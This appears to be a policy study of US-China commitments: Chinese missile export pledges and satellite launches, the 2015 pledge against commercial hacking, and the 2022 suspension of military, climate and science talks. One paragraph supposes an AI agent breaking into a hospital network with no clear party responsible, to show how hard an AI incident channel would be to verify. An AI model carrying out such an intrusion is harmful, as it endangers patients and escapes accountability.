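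In 1995 Chinese officials told Washington for the first time that their promise did not cover the annex, which lists controlled parts and technology. American officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether it did. Kan notes that the State Department said in a 1996 fact sheet that China's commitment covered both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress the annex was not included.

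In 1998 the Clinton administration made China a larger commercial offer: support for Chinese membership of the MTCR, more launches and a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for commercial satellites, in return for effective export controls and an end to help for certain missile programmes, including Iran's. China rejected the offer in April. Medeiros argues that Washington had misread the problem, because by then Chinese officials linked missile exports mainly to American arms sales to Taiwan.

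His explanation fits the promises China did make. Before the October 1997 summit, China promised to stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, after delivering about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered. The MTCR did not cover these missiles, and China's army and arms industry both objected to the promise. Clinton had privately assured President Jiang Zemin that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. In June 1998 Clinton repeated this publicly in China, and Beijing made its promise about South Asia.

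That promise held for only a few months. Gary Samore, then the senior nonproliferation official on the National Security Council staff, told Medeiros that Chinese firms increased their help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. One reason may have been India's nuclear tests that May. Relations got much worse in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China then suspended talks on weapons exports for about a year.

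### How the launch business weakened enforcement

US satellite makers, like AI chip makers today, depended on export licences. They lost business when Washington punished a Chinese violation and gained nothing directly when one was discovered. Launching satellites in China therefore gave them a reason to support good relations with China, but not to press it to keep its promise.

Clinton's policy generally favored these companies. Besides exempting communications satellites from missile sanctions, he transferred satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. His administration also waited until 2000, eight years after the delivery, to rule that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11s. An earlier ruling would have called for harsher penalties than those of 1991 and 1993, which could have restricted China's access to American markets. That gave the administration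 a commercial reason to wait, but it said the intelligence was inconclusive, and there is no direct evidence here that satellite makers caused the delay.

The launches also carried a military risk. China's Long March space rockets share boosters with its intercontinental missiles, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service history of the satellite trade last updated in 2003. In February 1996, a Long March exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted outside confirmation of the cause, so Loral led a review with other satellite companies, including Hughes. The reviewers met Chinese engineers and gave China their report before consulting the State Department.

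At least three classified studies reportedly found that the help had harmed American security, so a policy meant to reduce China's missile exports may have improved China's own missiles. Loral denied passing on significant technology. The engineers blamed the explosion on a faulty solder joint, which Loral called a "low-tech" matter. Loral later agreed to a $20 million settlement, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making unit, agreed to pay $32 million.

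The affair became a scandal in 1998, when press reports alleged that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite that February despite strong opposition from the Justice Department, which was investigating the company. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. The company denied receiving any favours. Congress passed a law that returned licensing to the State Department from March 1999. The satellite approved in February 1998 was the last to receive a presidential waiver, at least until late 2003, and China carried out no commercial launches between 2000 and late 2003.

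### The deal of 2000 and the rules of 2002

The Clinton administration stopped processing launch applications in February 2000. In November it offered to resume processing them, and to waive sanctions for past Chinese exports to Pakistan and Iran, in return for a clearer promise from China. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reports that the United States penalized the Pakistani and Iranian buyers rather than China. The penalties had little economic effect because both countries were already under American sanctions.

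Beijing agreed partly because it feared sanctions and wanted a good start with whoever won that month's US presidential election. An American official told Scoblic that China may also have been responding to Clinton having persuaded Congress to grant it permanent normal trade relations. A Chinese official involved in the talks told Medeiros that the pressure for a deal was far greater from within China than from Washington.

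In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile parts to Pakistan. Beijing first denied the report and then argued that its promise did not apply to older contracts. The new Bush administration rejected this argument. In September it imposed sanctions that again blocked satellite exports, ending the renewed inducement after about ten months.

China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002. It had promised rules that would require licences for listed goods, checks on the final buyer, and a way to block exports of unlisted goods that might contribute to a nuclear-capable missile. Kan reports that the new control list followed that of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), including the kinds of parts and technology that China and the United States had argued about since 1995. Chinese officials had previously relied on internal regulations that outsiders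 could not read.

A wish for better relations with the United States is a more likely explanation for this step than the launch business. The rules appeared two months before Jiang was due to meet President George W. Bush. The United States was still blocking satellite launches at the time and did not lift the ban in exchange, though China may also have hoped to win the launches back.

### Pressure, reputation and changing interests

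Medeiros concludes that American policy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing China's conduct. He credits it with getting Chinese leaders to take the subject seriously and make specific promises. But he finds it achieved much less on missiles than on nuclear exports, where Chinese leaders came to believe that restraint served their own security. He completed the dissertation before the 2002 rules, and might have judged the policy's effect on missiles somewhat more favorably a few months later.

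China would probably have shown some restraint even without American pressure. Demand for Chinese weapons fell after the Iran-Iraq war ended in 1988, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed their poor quality. Large quantities of cheap Russian arms then came onto the market. The Chinese government limited profits on arms exports to 5 per cent, and army companies moved into property, hotels and restaurants. Selling complete missiles was becoming less attractive just as the United States was demanding that China stop. Parts and technical help were still profitable, and helping Pakistan also had strategic value, which may be why those exports continued.

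Concern for reputation became more visible after 2002. In May 2004 China announced fines for two companies that had broken its missile export rules. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this as the first time Chinese authorities had publicised such a punishment, though the authorities gave few details of the companies or offences. The same month, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, and that summer it applied to join the MTCR. Some Foreign Ministry officials had long seen membership as part of becoming a responsible major power. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, which argued for China's admission, also pointed to a practical benefit: members might be able to take part in joint projects.

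The regime's 34 members met in Seoul that October and did not agree to admit China. An American official said the members doubted that China met their export-control standards, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). Shortly before the meeting, Washington had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, including Xinshidai, which it accused of spreading missile technology. In the 1980s, Xinshidai had been nominally responsible for helping to manage China's arms exports.

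The United States still limited its penalties when trade was at stake. On 18 September 2004 the State Department extended a waiver of separate import sanctions that could have affected $12 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Two months later the CIA director told Congress that Chinese organisations had helped Pakistan move towards mass production of short-range missiles in the second half of 2003, after the new rules took effect. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had testified that some Chinese organisations were working with missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and Iran without their government's knowledge, which implied that the government knew about others.

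The MTCR's members did not take up China's application at their next meeting, in 2005. In April 2026, NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed the application as under review.

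## The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. The United States had threatened sanctions first, as it had over Chinese missile exports. By the following summer, one security company was detecting far fewer intrusions by Chinese hackers, but the decline had begun more than a year before the announcement. In 2018, American and British officials accused China of breaking the promise.

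### What the presidents promised

The promise appears in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information by hacking, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Showing a breach therefore required showing that a government had stolen the information or knowingly helped the thief, and that the purpose was commercial advantage.

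The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Either country could still hack the other's ministries, or steal a defence company's designs for its own armed forces. American officials had long treated such spying as legitimate and commercial theft as cheating. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), an analysis for Congress, observed that China appeared to accept this distinction for the first time. It also reported doubt about whether the Chinese army, which did much of the hacking, shared Xi's intentions.

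Obama said that day that the US government did not hack companies for commercial gain. If so, the promise did not require Washington to stop anything, and Washington could not punish Chinese cheating by resuming what it had given up. It would have to use another penalty, such as sanctions.

The two governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, to review how promptly and how well each answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. A hotline would deal with disputes over those requests, and a separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for how states behave online. The Chinese agencies assigned to the dialogue included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

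Some observers doubted that anyone would answer the hotline. A post on the legal blog Lawfare, quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), reported that China's military had sometimes ignored test calls on its existing line with the US military.

### The pressure before the summit

The hacking became a major public issue in early 2013. *The New York Times* disclosed an intrusion aimed at its reporters, and the security company Mandiant traced years of theft from businesses to a Chinese army unit. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) cites a commission that estimated the theft of American intellectual property at $300 billion a year and blamed China for 50 to 80 per cent of it. Then Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying drew attention away from China and gave Beijing an easy reply to American accusations.

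The hacking harmed American companies, but those with business in China had reason to avoid a public quarrel. Prosecutors made some of the cases public. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. That August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen data on the C-17, F-22 and F-35 military aircraft, and he later pleaded guilty.

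The officers were unlikely to stand trial in America, so the indictment mostly embarrassed China. Sanctions could cost Chinese companies money. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of people and firms responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, news outlets reported that his administration was preparing to use similar penalties against Chinese companies and individuals.

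Xi was due in Washington less than four weeks later. He sent a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, for talks from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). On 16 September Obama told American business leaders that the measures he was preparing would show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". Rollins and colleagues cite press reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at the US government's request before the visit. On 22 September Xi said in Seattle that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form".

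This sequence is good evidence that the threat helped to produce the promise. Sanctions were likely, and they would have humiliated Xi if they came just before his first state visit, which had a fixed date. The threat came from the other party to the deal rather than from voters, companies or allies, though those groups mattered indirectly. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, judged that publicity about the thefts had probably given the US government the political support to confront China.

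After the announcement, Obama said the United States would still use sanctions against cyber criminals "either retrospectively or prospectively" and asked, "are words followed by actions?" (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). By mid-October, the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the April order.

Other governments quickly sought the same promise. Britain obtained one in 2015, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted similar language that November. Germany also reached an agreement with China. Australia followed in April 2017, according to ASPI's *Careful what you wish for* (2018). If China resumed commercial hacking, it would then break its word to several governments, and each could complain in its own name. The later commitments added no common way to detect a breach and no agreed penalty for one.

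### What FireEye counted

FireEye published the first detailed measurements in June 2016. It counted successful remote entries into victims' networks by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It found 262 of these compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations. More than 70 compromises were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Only 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the promise.

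FireEye counted 262 compromises over 40 months, an average of fewer than seven new ones a month, so many of the 70 active in April 2014 had probably begun earlier. The fall could therefore reflect both fewer break-ins and companies removing hackers who had been inside for months. FireEye probably also undercounted the most recent intrusions, because companies often take months to notice an intruder.

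FireEye could see only what its customers' systems and its own investigations revealed. It had to infer who the hackers were from evidence such as their tools, working hours and language settings. Above all, it counted break-ins of every kind, including those at government agencies, while the promise covered only commercial theft. A fall in other kinds of spying would have lowered the count without showing that China was keeping the promise.

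In the intrusions that continued after the promise, it was hard to tell commercial theft from spying for national security. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Such software could guide a missile or improve a commercial product, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify such a theft without knowing who eventually used the data. In several other cases, hackers installed back doors or took passwords, but FireEye did not see them remove any business secrets.

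Still, the fall was probably real. American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions (Sanger, 2016, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*). A State Department report that month was more cautious, noting that private security firms disagreed about whether China was curbing large-scale attacks (Washington Free Beacon, *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'*). But two years later, the US government's counterintelligence centre still described Chinese activity as lower than before the promise.

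The Obama administration did not claim success either. A senior official told reporters that it was still assessing China's compliance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. The official was encouraged that China sent senior leaders to the second round of the dialogue that June, even after the US Secretary of Homeland Security pulled out because of a mass shooting in Orlando.

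### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, so the promise cannot have started it. Several other changes took place around the same time:

| Possible cause | When it appeared | Could it have started the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity and the indictment of Chinese officers | February 2013 to May 2014 | Yes |
| Xi's campaign against corruption | From early 2013 | Yes |
| Better concealment | One clear case in late 2014 | Only by making some of the fall an illusion |
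| The threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | No, but it could have deepened the fall |
| The promise itself | September 2015 | No, but it could have prolonged the fall |
| The main reorganisation of army cyber units | December 2015 | No, though Xi had begun centralising control earlier |

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote the American part of ASPI's study, puts most weight on changes inside China. Many army hackers had been stealing for private gain after work, using equipment they had set up for their official duties. Xi's anti-corruption campaign made that dangerous. Then the army gathered its scattered cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, which was to concentrate on military goals. On this account, Xi promised to stop hacking that he already wanted to control for his own reasons.

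American pressure may have helped him do so. ASPI also published an analysis suggesting that China's top leaders may not have known the full extent of what army units were doing, or how likely they were to be caught. If so, Xi learned more about his own army from Mandiant's report and the indictment, which also embarrassed him abroad. That would make it hard to separate American pressure from Chinese reform even with complete records, and no public Chinese record shows how Xi reached his decision.

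The threat of sanctions probably did more to bring about the promise than to reduce the hacking. FireEye saw a further drop in hacking just before Xi's visit and thought someone might have ordered it to avoid bad publicity. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, listed the threat of sanctions as one of several causes of the decline.

Concealment is harder to assess, since the best-hidden intrusions would be missing from every count. FireEye found no coordinated change in tactics. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed the most familiar of them in late 2014. Another apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using American servers to attack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools. These groups do not seem to have all been following one order from Beijing.

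### Fewer but quieter thefts

By 2018 investigators had found that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were reportedly much better at hiding. Segal therefore argues in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that the right measure is the damage to American economic interests, not the number of attacks. A few well-chosen thefts could do as much harm as many clumsy ones.

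The best-documented case involves a group that security researchers call APT10. It broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, through which it could reach many clients at once. In December 2018 Britain and its allies publicly blamed the campaign on the Ministry of State Security, one of the agencies China had assigned to its cybercrime dialogue with Washington. American prosecutors charged two alleged members of the group. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* expressed the highest level of confidence that APT10 was responsible, and concluded that "elements of the Chinese government" were not keeping the 2015 promise to Britain.

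A year earlier, American prosecutors had charged three other Chinese nationals with hacking companies in finance, engineering and technology between 2011 and May 2017. The alleged hacking continued for more than a year and a half after the promise. But an indictment of individuals does not by itself show that their government knew about the alleged hacking.

Other accusations went further than their evidence supported. ASPI and its partners concluded in September 2018 that China was clearly or probably in breach of its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia. For Germany, ASPI cited an industry survey in which 53 per cent of companies reported being affected by cyber espionage, but the figure did not distinguish China from other culprits. Its main Australian example after the agreement was an attack on a university.

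The US government's assessments also differed. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) reported that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before the 2015 promise. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors with security clearances, or technology and communications firms whose products and services support networks worldwide. Many of those intrusions could have been ordinary espionage.

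Some press coverage nevertheless presented the centre's report as evidence that the threat was growing despite the promise. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* called that reading somewhat misleading, partly because the centre and the two presidents had defined the offence differently. The centre's definition, taken from a US law, covers any theft of a trade secret or proprietary information, whatever the thief's purpose. An intrusion could therefore count as economic espionage in US statistics without breaking the promise.

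### When the trade conflict began

The Trump administration opened an investigation of Chinese technology policy in August 2017 and asked for consultations. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which ran the investigation, said China's commerce ministry called it "irresponsible". The USTR reported its findings in March 2018, and Trump ordered work on tariffs the same day. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) listed hacking last among four complaints about China.

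The trade report had little evidence on whether China had broken its promise. ASPI's analyst found that most of the thefts the report described, including those from SolarWorld and the nuclear company Westinghouse, happened before 2015. An update that November said the hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. Both this and the counterintelligence centre's finding can be true, because the centre was comparing 2018 with the years before the promise. But the trade office was also defending tariffs the president had already imposed.

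Neither government formally withdrew from the promise. In 2018, the State Department said it was monitoring China's adherence and might pursue "continued dialogue", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *State Department 'monitoring China's adherence' to 2015 agreement on espionage*. The trade office had already accused China of violating the promise.

The trade conflict weakened the link between hacking and punishment. In 2015 Xi could expect to avoid specific sanctions by making a specific promise. The United States imposed the 2018 tariffs in response to a whole industrial policy, and by September it had extended them to about $200 billion of further Chinese imports. Xi could not expect Trump to lift them just because Chinese intelligence stopped stealing trade secrets. China already faced heavy penalties, and a little more hacking might not add much to them. China also had more reason to steal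 technology that its companies could no longer easily buy or license.

The trade conflict did not start the new thefts, though, because APT10's campaign was already under way in 2017, before the tariffs. ASPI thought China had concluded that its hackers were now discreet enough for Western governments to tolerate, and would carry on unless those governments put more pressure on it. The earlier pressure seems to have made the hackers fewer and more careful, but it had not persuaded China to give up the most valuable thefts.

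Later assessments are gloomier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) again described the theft of foreign intellectual property "at industrial scale". *China's cyberespionage will increase, despite pushback* (2022) predicted that penalties for individual hackers might change China's tactics but not its overall direction. The 2015 promise also did not cover company insiders who stole secrets without hacking, and Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insider theft more damaging than hacking.

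### Who could have defended the promise

A company that finds an intruder may learn which files the hackers copied. It usually cannot tell who paid them, whether a Chinese official knew, or which factory received the designs. Intelligence agencies may know more, but publishing the proof can reveal how they got it. If the proof stays secret, voters and allies have to trust the accusing government, and Snowden's leaks had given many of them a reason to doubt what it said.

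The number of people involved makes the problem worse. FireEye's 72 groups may have included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying state support. Some contractors who build hacking tools for the Ministry of State Security also use them for private crime, according to ASPI's *Recent Chinese cyber intrusions signal a strategic shift*. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese people. Obama accepted this, but asked him to show that the state was not sponsoring the theft and would act against people who did it on their own. The word "knowingly" protected an honest government from blame for crimes it had not ordered. It may also have encouraged Chinese agencies to make their involvement easier to deny, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) suggested.

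The promise also had no obvious defenders inside China. Companies that received stolen designs gained when it was broken. Chinese companies were also at risk of being hacked, but an agreement to leave American firms alone did little to protect them. The American victims had good reason to want the promise kept, but they could press only their own government, which then had to decide whether another round of sanctions was worthwhile.

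An AI incident could raise similar doubts about who was responsible. If an AI agent running on rented servers broke into a hospital network, investigators might not know whether a ministry, a company or a criminal had deployed it, or whether anyone had intended the attack. A government could truthfully deny ordering the attack and still have failed to supervise the developer. In 2015 the two sides named the agencies that would handle requests and set a schedule for reviewing the answers. They have not publicly done either for the AI incident channel. The channel requires less of governments than the 2015 promise did, because a government can report an accident without admitting to a crime or giving up a source of stolen technology. But outsiders would still have trouble judging whether it had told the truth.

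## Military, climate and science channels under strain

The hacking promise had almost no defenders inside China. Outside support for other US-China channels has varied widely, so comparing them gives some idea of what supporters can achieve. On 5 August 2022 China broke off military talks, in which hardly anyone outside the two governments had a stake, and climate talks, which American states, cities, companies and many other countries supported. It kept a 1979 science agreement, but a year later that agreement ran into trouble in Washington, and American scientists campaigned to save it.

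### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan in 2022. China claims the island and objects to official contact between it and the United States. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three military channels with the United States and suspended five other kinds of cooperation (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

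| What China stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Agreed November 2023; first call September 2024 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Agreed November 2023; first meeting January 2024 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Agreed November 2023; first meeting April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | During 2024; a charter flight carried 116 people home that June |
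| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear date |
| Work against transnational crime | No clear date |
| Work against illegal drugs | Agreed November 2023; working group met January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Agreed 14 November 2022 |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping restarted the climate talks when they met in Bali. They restarted the military and drug talks a year later, at a summit near San Francisco that also led to the Geneva AI talks.

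Beijing chose carefully which contacts to cut. The Diplomat's *China suspends military dialogues climate change talks with US* (2022) observed that they covered issues the Biden administration cared about most. More than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2022, most of them from fentanyl and similar drugs, which traffickers often made with Chinese chemicals. Few subjects in US-China relations mattered more to American voters, so Beijing could gain leverage by withholding drug cooperation. It did not suspend trade or the science agreement, which it wanted to keep.

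Some later accounts, including UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, say that China also suspended a hotline. The official list does not include one, though Chinese commanders reportedly did not return American calls that week.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Officers from both sides meet every year under the agreement, with working groups in between, to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents. They can review an accident at these meetings, but the agreement gives them no way to talk while one is unfolding.

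That gap mattered on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, but for the first several hours he could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls.

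In November 2014 the two defence ministries added two non-binding memoranda. One deals with notice of major military activities. The other sets rules for encounters at sea, and in September 2015 the ministries extended it to encounters in the air. Crews are supposed to identify themselves, say what they intend to do, and avoid anything the other side could mistake for an attack, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at it. Pilots are also supposed to keep a safe distance, but they judge for themselves what is safe in the circumstances. The rules do not cover coast guards or China's maritime militia of fishing boats, and China relies on both in disputed waters.

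The two militaries also want different things from the rules. The US Navy wants to operate near China safely, while China wants it to operate farther away. Chinese officers have compared such rules to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver. After maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military again objected to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

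The two presidents have also had a hotline since 1998, and the defence ministries have had one since 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had tried a hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

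Some of these silences were deliberate. Others probably resulted more from China's system, in which an officer who answers the phone cannot say much until the leadership has decided what happened and whom to blame. Better communications equipment would not remove that delay. The AI incident channel could face the same problem, since the official on duty might need approval from several agencies before admitting that anything had gone wrong.

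China has often cut military contact in protest, including after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and over US arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The United States has done the same on a smaller scale. It restricted contacts after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided in 2001, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific.

It is unclear how much the talks improve safety. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But the increase began about a year before Pelosi's visit, when the talks were still running and both sides had accepted the rules. Dangerous intercepts became rarer after the two presidents agreed at their November 2023 summit to resume talks. However, Xi may have told his commanders to show restraint before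 and after the summit, in which case the meetings contributed little to the decline.

### Who missed the military talks

No company lost sales when the military talks stopped. Retired officers from the two countries hold their own dialogue, and some scholars specialise in the subject, but neither group can penalise a government for staying away from the official talks.

American allies did care about reopening the lines, because a collision could draw them into a war. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, backed Washington's efforts to reopen them. China had already refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold a formal meeting there with his American counterpart. The United States had imposed sanctions on Li in 2018 over Russian weapons purchases, and Beijing wanted those lifted first. Xi removed Li that October for unrelated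 reasons, and three weeks later he agreed to restart the talks. Li's removal took away one obstacle, and Xi also wanted a smooth visit to San Francisco, where he was courting American investors. Allied appeals may have helped a little, but they had not changed his mind in June.

The military talks have since continued through a change of president and a tariff war. Officers met twice in 2026 under the maritime agreement. At the second meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, they reviewed how the encounter rules had worked that year (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026). General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, in Canada in September. Talks at that level had lapsed for two years, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarises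 *South China Morning Post* reporting.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit in Washington that month also produced a promise to speed up work on crisis communications between the two militaries. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible". By November they were still working on the text. Kommersant reports that Beijing was keen, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover. Existing arrangements suit an accidental collision, but specialists doubt that they would help much in a confrontation over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

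A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the first was in October 2020. Four meetings in six years is a slow pace for a group meant to prevent crises, though Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American account, calls the meeting annual.

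On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still reported only that the militaries had been working to finalise the text in November. In the past, Washington usually asked for military talks and Beijing withheld them, but Washington seems to be the hesitant side on this memorandum.

### Climate talks and their supporters

The Beijing summit of November 2014 that produced the encounter rules also produced a joint announcement on climate change. President Barack Obama said the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030, and that sources other than fossil fuels would supply about 20 per cent of its energy by then. Neither target was binding. But the two countries together produced roughly two fifths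 of the world's emissions, and their announcement made it much easier for other governments to believe in the global deal they reached in Paris a year later.

When Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, the deal's American supporters organised within days. The governors of California, New York and Washington State founded an alliance that about two dozen states eventually joined. More than 1,200 governors, mayors, businesses, investors and universities signed a declaration called "We Are Still In". California's governor, Jerry Brown, was in Beijing that week to sign a clean technology agreement, and Xi received him. Canada, China and the European Union began holding a yearly meeting of climate ministers.

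None of this kept the official US-China talks going. China Focus notes that climate cooperation had depended on leaders and their envoys, and shrank when Trump withdrew his support. It recovered under Biden, and at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, the two governments promised to set up a working group on cutting emissions, including methane, during the 2020s. The group had achieved little by the time China suspended the talks nine months later.

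American states and companies could do nothing about that suspension, because Xi did not need their votes or money. Other governments had somewhat more influence over him. China presents itself as a leader of the developing countries, many of which are badly exposed to climate change, and John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, said the suspension punished those countries more than the United States. When Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, nearly 200 countries were holding their annual climate negotiations in Egypt, and the lack of talks between the two largest emitters was conspicuous. This may have been one reason climate talks resumed a year before the military ones.

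The fullest agreement came a year later, in the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, named after the California estate where the envoys had met. Both governments supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also promised that their next national targets would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas, whereas China's earlier targets had mainly concerned carbon dioxide. The statement revived the working group and called for a meeting of states, provinces and cities, which took place in Berkeley in May 2024.

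Trump ordered a second US exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered US withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Official climate talks with China had stopped by then. At the September 2026 summit, China instead committed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC News.

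Links between Californian and Chinese institutions outlasted the official talks. California had signed a memorandum with China's environment ministry in April 2022, four months before Pelosi's visit, and the eight countermeasures did not mention it. Governor Gavin Newsom met Xi in Beijing in October 2023 and went to the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, to which the federal government sent no senior officials. These contacts let regulators exchange information on subjects such as carbon markets and electric vehicles. But California cannot set a national emissions target or represent the United States at the UN.

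China kept at least one Sunnylands promise after the United States had left their climate dialogue. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as the two governments had agreed, though many analysts thought the number too low. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so its manufacturers gain when countries burn less fossil fuel. That business and China's standing with other governments gave Beijing reasons to keep the promise even without dialogue with Washington.

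China Focus contrasts the decline of climate cooperation with the survival of the unofficial AI dialogues. The comparison is not quite fair, because the official AI talks also lapsed and many unofficial climate contacts survived.

### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. The agreement is binding but does not require either government to fund research. It sets common terms, such as who owns an invention, and American and Chinese agencies arrange their own projects under it. Researchers in one of the best-known projects followed about 250,000 Chinese women in the 1990s and confirmed that taking folic acid around the start of pregnancy greatly reduces the risk of serious brain and spine defects in the baby.

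For decades the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement about every five years with little argument, including in 2018 under the Trump administration. The next renewal was due in August 2023. A few months after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon that February, ten House Republicans asked the State Department to let the agreement expire, arguing that joint research could strengthen China's military. One of their examples was a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons together.

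Two Stanford physicists, Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, organised a letter urging Biden to renew the US-China Science and Technology Agreement, and more than 1,000 academics signed it. They argued that without the agreement the United States would lose access to good work, because Chinese researchers now led in many fields. The State Department sought a six-month extension that same week. It is unclear whether the letter prompted the request, because the two came so close together and officials said they needed time to negotiate better terms.

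A second six-month extension followed in early 2024. The agreement lapsed on 27 August while negotiations were still under way. Most joint research between universities continued because it had never depended on the agreement, but government agencies lost the legal cover for new projects with Chinese partners.

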